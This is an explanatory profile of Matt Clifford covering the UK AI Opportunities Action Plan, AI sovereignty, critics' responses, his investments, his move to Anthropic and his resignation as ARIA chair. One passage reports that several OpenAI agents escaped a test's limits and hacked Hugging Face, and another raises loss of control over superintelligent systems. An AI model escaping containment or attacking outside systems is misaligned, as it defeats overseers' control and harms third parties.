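Rajan suggested to Clifford that AI might make a few owners enormously wealthy while destroying other people's jobs. Clifford said he shared the worry about concentrated wealth and power, and that it was one reason he had put AI sovereignty in the plan. He had been discussing AI sovereignty since at least early 2023, when Sifted titled a podcast with him *Seven-figure salaries and AI sovereignty*.

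Clifford argues that new technology makes a country richer but harms some of its people, and that a modern state taxes the gains to look after them. The state can't do this if the gains go abroad while the harm happens at home. He cited a speech by the American vice-president, JD Vance, in Paris in February 2025, and took it to mean that the future of AI would be American models running on American chips. Britain could then lose tax revenue just when it had the most people to help.

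Clifford defines AI sovereignty as having enough important AI companies to get a seat in international negotiations, something to bargain with, and a share of the profits to distribute. He said self-sufficiency is impossible, even for the United States. He said in the Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For* that his thinking drew partly on the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on "weaponised interdependence", the way states that control the hubs of a global network can use them to coerce others.

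Clifford has changed his mind about compute. In early 2024 he told ChinaTalk that British companies could expect to use data centres in allied countries for the foreseeable future, and that if they ever couldn't, Britain would probably have "bigger problems". He supported only a fairly small national supply, for start-ups, academics and strategic priorities. In April 2026 he told the BBC that Britain could buy computing abroad most of the time, until one day it could not, and compared this to what happened to energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

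Events had given Clifford some support by the summer. The United States put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models for about three weeks in 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). A peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute told the Lords in June that people had known for a while that access to American models might be restricted (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). But a data centre in Culham doesn't help someone who has lost the right to use the model. Britain would need its own model, or an open one that anybody can download. Another interview Clifford gave in 2026, summarised by Mondaq, covered how open models were catching up with the frontier in months instead of years. If so, being cut off would set Britain back by months, and it would be hard to justify a costly national champion on those grounds alone.

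The tax argument also depends on how the gains are split between the companies that sell AI and the businesses that use it. If a British law firm uses an American model to do twice as much work, Britain can still tax the firm's extra profits and wages, and only the fee for the model goes abroad. If many AI companies compete, that fee should be small, and Britain could do well without owning any of them. Clifford's fear is justified if one or two companies can charge whatever they like.

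His own firm shows how hard it is to keep companies in Britain. Entrepreneur First tells its founders that they should probably raise their first serious money in Silicon Valley, and he acknowledged that people had criticised him for it. He blames the lack of British capital. He says that pension funds held about three quarters of their assets in shares in the late 1990s and hold about a quarter now, and that none of the nearly $1 billion he has raised for venture funds came from a British pension fund.

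### Adoption

Asked what a prime minister should do first, Clifford told the BBC that adopting AI was most important. Inventing the steam engine mattered, he said, but building railways to every town mattered far more. He admitted that this slightly contradicted his worry about concentrated wealth, because if most of the gains go to users, it is less of a disaster that the makers are American.

A footnote in the plan cites *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries benefit from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through the whole economy. Clifford thinks Britain has an unusual amount at stake because AI will transform the industries it relies on for growth (finance, professional services, life sciences and the creative industries). He said the City of London could boom if it adopts AI quickly and shrink if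 foreign rivals are faster. He also said Britain has been slower than most rich countries to adopt digital technology.

Clifford expects the disruption to cost some people their jobs and does not think the country is ready for it, but he doubts that office work for young people will disappear. His example was chess, which is far more popular now than when a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He conceded that chess is a niche. It is also an especially favourable example, because people enjoy watching other people play chess, and office work such as accounting has no such audience.

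Of his arguments for growth, this one least requires Britain to join the race at the frontier, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with what he said in 2023. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, he had warned MPs about societies handing control to AI, which he expected to become part of "all our social and economic processes". Rapid adoption is how that would happen. The two views are compatible if somebody first makes sure the systems are safe to rely on, but he did not mention that condition when he urged people to adopt AI in the BBC interview.

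### The plan's forecasts

The 2023 warnings and the 2025 plan are both based on the premise that AI will soon be far more capable because companies are spending so much more on each generation of models. Clifford told MPs in 2023 that this was why outsiders should test models before release. In the plan he wrote that training frontier models took 10,000 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2019, that a similar rise was likely by 2029, and that Britain should therefore own part of the industry.

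That forecast of a 10,000-fold rise in five years is ten times the rise he assumed for public compute in the same document. If the higher forecast is right, the twentyfold expansion he recommended will leave British researchers ten times further behind than he allowed for.

He also predicted that there would "very soon" be agents, systems that can take an objective, work out how to reach it and act. OpenAI released one, Operator, ten days after the Action Plan came out, and by late 2026 agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

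Clifford forecast that, if progress continued at the same rate, AI would be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security" in 2029. The security part has largely come true, as the American export controls show. AI is not yet a dominant factor in the economic performance of Britain, where the Resolution Foundation's *Growth Mais day* (2026) called recent growth "exceptionally weak", but there are three years left.

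Some specialists now expect much more than that by 2029. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of AISI, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's (2026) summary of an interview recorded in June. Irving thinks the companies' plans for controlling such systems might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work once the systems exceed human ability. If his dates are right, the outcome missing from Clifford's bet falls within the period the plan covers.

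### Catastrophic risk since 2024

In June 2023, The Irish Times reported Clifford as saying that the thing to focus on was knowing how to control AI models, "because right now we don't". He does not appear to have said anything as direct in public since 2024, or to have explained why the subject faded from his work.

The 76-minute BBC interview contains no discussion of AI-made weapons or loss of control. In its last quarter, Rajan brought up Hassabis's concern that companies are racing when they should slow down and collaborate, and asked about the few people who hold so much power. Clifford addressed the point about power but not the one about racing. He said that it would be wrong to try to stop people like Hassabis or Sam Altman of OpenAI, and that what mattered was for the country to have a seat at the table. A follow-up episode, Radical with Amol Rajan's *Is AI Coming for Your Job?*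 (2026), took listeners' questions on AI's risks, but those listed in its description are about capitalism, creativity, universal basic income, inequality and how the government copes with the pace of AI.

Clifford still sometimes discusses AI's dangers. In March 2026 he talked about AI in warfare and who controls it with the former Conservative minister Rory Stewart, in The Rest Is Politics' *The Future of Warfare* (2026). The interview that Mondaq summarised covers how AI is changing the balance between cyber attackers and defenders. In that interview he also opposed a British AI Act and argued for applying existing law and building up bodies like AISI. This is a firmer position than he took in the plan, where he asked only for clarity about regulation. He expected the hardest part of the transition to be "managing the adjustment, not the technology", in the summary's words, whereas in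 2023 the technology had been a large part of his worry.

In the Cosmos Institute interview, Clifford came closest to explaining how his two government jobs fit together. He listed AISI, the summit and the Action Plan as parts of one effort, and said all his work came from wanting as many people as possible to live in abundance, with real freedom to shape their lives. He called the arrival of powerful AI the most important transition of his lifetime. He thought a successful Britain might be one of the best ways to make it go well, though he joked that some people would call this his most irrational belief.

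## How did AI safety advocates and other critics respond?

The Action Plan had a mostly friendly reception in January 2025. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan* has comments from seven people at universities, professional bodies and a research institute. All seven found something to welcome, and none mentioned biological weapons or loss of control. Those who raised safety mostly meant harms that AI already causes.

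### Regulators and public trust

The most detailed criticism came from Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society. She liked the idea of using the government's spending power to shape AI, and the promise of more resources for regulators. But she warned ministers against formally giving regulators growth goals, which is close to what Clifford proposed in recommendation 28. She said regulators are there to protect the public and "could become discredited if they are not seen to be doing so". She thought nothing would hold AI back more than a loss of public confidence.

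Marcus and Clifford disagree about what slows adoption. Clifford put some of the blame on cautious regulators, while Marcus thought people would accept AI only if they could see someone protecting them. Her example was health data, where earlier attempts to share medical records had caused a backlash. Her argument is strong there because patients can refuse to share their records, but it is weaker for something like a chatbot, which people can try without trusting anyone much.

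She also asked what would make government departments admit that a pilot had failed. Clifford had recommended publishing pilot results, but a department that has spent money on a bad system has a reason to keep quiet about it.

Marcus asked the government to look beyond "a narrow subset of extreme risks" and produce a plan for dealing with broader harms. A month later, Peter Kyle did the reverse by renaming AISI and removing bias from its work. Marcus's colleague Michael Birtwistle said this could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed" (Fortune, 2025). His criticism applied to ministers rather than to Clifford, who had asked them to expand AISI's research. People who worry mainly about engineered pandemics could reasonably have preferred the narrower remit.

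### AISI and the missing law

Hardly anyone objected to supporting AISI. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for IT workers, approved of the plan's view that safety and proportionate regulation could set Britain apart. He went further than Clifford by saying that strong technical standards and guardrails must govern frontier AI. Anthony Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds, wanted people closely involved wherever AI does safety-critical work, because generative models produce false information and fail unpredictably.

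The best-known demands for binding rules on catastrophic risk went to ministers rather than to Clifford. In September 2026, the MPs and peers who wanted a ban on superintelligence wrote to Andy Burnham, and Des Browne's case for an international ban was also directed at governments. Ministers were the right target, because Clifford could only recommend a law and they had let their promise to consult on one lapse. Clifford can be criticised, to a lesser degree, for not using the plan to ask for more than the companies' voluntary promises, since he knew better than almost anyone how weak those were.

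Others thought Britain had already worried too much about AI safety. Bhatti (2025) welcomed the plan in *UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan Offers a Promising Pathway*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. She listed "an excessive focus on AI safety" among the country's earlier mistakes. By her account, Clifford was now correcting a mistake he had helped to make, since he had organised the summit that did much to create that focus.

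Several critics focused more on who would gain from AI and who would lose. A commentary in the University of Birmingham's *The UK's AI Action Plan* accused the plan of sidestepping the jobs that automation could destroy and called public trust "a major blind spot". In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2026) argued that Labour's approach could strengthen the technology monopolies, and wanted more democratic access to AI and different forms of ownership. Shweta Singh of the University of Warwick pointed out that Google already owned DeepMind, the best-known AI company in Britain. Clifford shared Singh's concern, and the Sovereign AI unit was his response to it.

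### His investments

Critics who named Clifford mostly objected to his influence and his money. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* describes a 2024 Financial Times report, published before the plan, in which critics said he had too much say over AI policy for someone unelected. Some also disliked his focus on safety. One critic found it "puzzling" that he could go from running the summit to "basically crafting the government's AI strategy". Others attributed his access to his being "warm and personable" and knowing how to work with politicians.

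These complaints are hard to weigh without knowing who made them, but they are evidence of how people saw him. In 2024 some critics thought he was too preoccupied with disaster. By February 2025 the main complaint was that he was too close to the industry.

The UK government published a list of his interests that month. He had direct stakes in nearly 40 businesses, four more through a holding company, and money in six private funds. Some of the businesses, such as the childcare company Koru Kids, have little to do with AI policy, but others are clearly relevant to it, including Helsing, a German military AI company, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which runs a market in computing time. The largest conflict was probably Entrepreneur First, since it invests in the kind of start-up the plan was meant to help.

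When Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities on 13 January 2025, he accepted these conditions:

- He would make no new investments in AI, AI safety tools, computing infrastructure or digital skills.
- He would keep out of decisions to buy or sell his existing holdings in those fields, and out of all public procurement decisions.
- He would try to sell his stake in Faculty, a British AI consultancy that works for the government, for no more than it was worth when he signed. He did sell it.
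- He would give Entrepreneur First no investment advice while he was in the job or for ten weeks afterwards.

The rule about Faculty was strict because it stopped him from profiting on the sale even if the company's value had risen. The conditions only froze most of his other holdings, so he would still gain if a policy he recommended made AI start-ups more valuable. He also had to withdraw from discussing any matter in which he had a financial interest. A strict reading of that rule would have covered much of his own plan, so he and the department must have read it more loosely.

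The conditions on Clifford's job as adviser also came late, four months after he had finished his review for the plan. For the review, the government had promised only that officials would help him handle conflicts of interest.

Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, made the best-known objection. The Guardian's *Beeban Kidron Joins Calls Against Prime Minister's AI Advisor Over Tech-Firm Interests* (2025) appeared on 24 February, during a fight over whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work without permission. Clifford had recommended looser rules, which would save AI start-ups money. ITPro quotes her as saying that "if you only listen to those who stand to benefit from a policy", you will hear that it is a great idea.

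Her remark is a criticism of the government at least as much as of Clifford, because she was complaining about whom ministers listened to. Her point holds even if Clifford sincerely believed in his recommendation. Ministers could reply that anyone who understands start-ups well enough to write such a plan probably owns shares in some. That justifies asking an investor for advice, but not asking only one. Ministers did not accept his recommendation on copyright, so his influence there had limits.

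### From Number 10 to Anthropic

Clifford was meant to serve as adviser until January 2026, but he left at the end of July 2025, citing family reasons. Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* (2025) relayed a Sky News report that he had no policy disagreement with the government. There is no reason to read his departure as a protest about safety or anything else. He remained chair of ARIA.

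On 1 September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic in London as managing director of international affairs. He leads the company's dealings with governments outside North America and reports to Tino Cuéllar, the chief global affairs officer, who had arrived the month before. Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley summit with Clifford as his sherpa, was already advising Anthropic, which had attended the summit.

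Clifford said the public should have "real agency" over how their societies develop and use AI, and that Anthropic took this seriously, The Stack reported. Anthropic described the work as maintaining "productive relationships with governments in every region". Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner, shared the news online with the comment "Ah the beautiful revolving door".

Clifford had left Number 10 more than a year earlier, and the ten-week limit on his investment advice had expired the previous autumn. His published conditions had never covered which companies he could work for after he left. The difficulty was that he planned to stay on as chair of ARIA.

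### The resignation from ARIA

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had questioned Clifford after Bletchley, objected within days. In a letter of 4 September to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), she called Clifford's plan "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA funds research with public money, and much of that research uses or concerns AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether ministers thought any conflict was too serious to manage by having someone leave the room.

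The first half of Onwurah's letter was about safety. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. She did not connect this to Clifford's new job, though he would now represent one of those companies to the government.

Officials had known about the job since 31 July. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah in a letter of 18 September that they had assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and information from ARIA could not be used to help the company. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Anthropic had said the two roles would not conflict.

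The arrangement had been public for less than a week when Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, having made the decision the day before. He wrote that he had just completed his first full term and did not want the new job to become "a distraction from ARIA’s incredible work". *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford replied to one critic that nobody had asked him to resign. These accounts can both be true, because he made the decision two days after a committee chair had publicly objected and could have given way to pressure without being asked to resign.

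One critic wrote that he would stay on for six months, but McDonald's letter gives an end date of 6 November, two months after the resignation. Times Higher Education reported the same date and said that Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, had asked him to stay while the government looked for a successor.

McDonald set tighter rules for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford could not use his position to help the company raise money or improve its public profile. He had to withdraw from decisions affecting the wider AI sector if they might benefit Anthropic disproportionately. He also had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

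These rules make the August decision look worse. If ARIA had to avoid new partnerships with a leading AI company for two months because of its chair, it is hard to see how he could have done the job properly for years. McDonald did not answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious to manage, but he said he had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process.

A second committee chair, Liam Byrne, had asked for more in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). In this letter of 7 September, he asked Reynolds to publish the assessments and the advice behind them. He also asked whether the government would review its rules on people moving between senior policy roles and large technology companies. Byrne was annoyed that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

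Both chairs put their questions to ministers, and the affair reflects worse on the government than on Clifford. Officials had a month to consider the conflict before it became public, and they approved an arrangement that he gave up within days of the disclosure. Clifford's mistake was to think he could keep both jobs.

### Sovereign AI and an American employer

In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, published on the website openDemocracy, Darling (2026) argued that Clifford was supposed to champion British AI companies against their American rivals. He wrote that those companies would now compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who, through his work for the public, had gained the phone number of every politician who mattered.

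Darling also worried about what Clifford knew as chair of ARIA, which has £800 million of public money to hand out. The agency sees confidential information about young British companies, and Anthropic buys young companies. Darling counted at least four acquisitions in 2026, including a biotech firm for a reported $400 million. A promise to stay out of "Anthropic-related" business was therefore too narrow, because a start-up with no connection to Anthropic when ARIA discusses it could become an acquisition target a year later.

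The claim that British start-ups will suffer is less certain. Dom Hallas, who runs the start-ups' trade body, the Startup Coalition, was delighted by the appointment and joked that Anthropic was the "most British-coded major lab". Darling quoted him as proof that the British technology industry has accepted being an outpost of an American empire. But Hallas represents the companies that Darling thinks will lose, and many of them build their products on American models. They may gain more from having a friendly contact at Anthropic than they lose when that contact bids against them for contracts.

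Anthropic pays Clifford to influence governments, not to help them influence the company. This weakens another defence he could offer, which is that Britain needs influence over the frontier companies wherever they are based and he can provide some from inside one.

Eight days after Clifford started, a dispute arose over the safety testing he had helped to set up. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. People in Britain feared that only the US government would now be able to review frontier models. According to Clifford, Anthropic had agreed at Bletchley to such tests, and AISI had carried some out in 2024.

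Nothing suggests that Clifford was involved in the refusal, and he had little time to be. But the refusal matters more than who chairs ARIA to anyone mainly concerned about catastrophic risk. AISI still has no legal right to see a model, and Clifford's job now includes Anthropic's relations with the British government.
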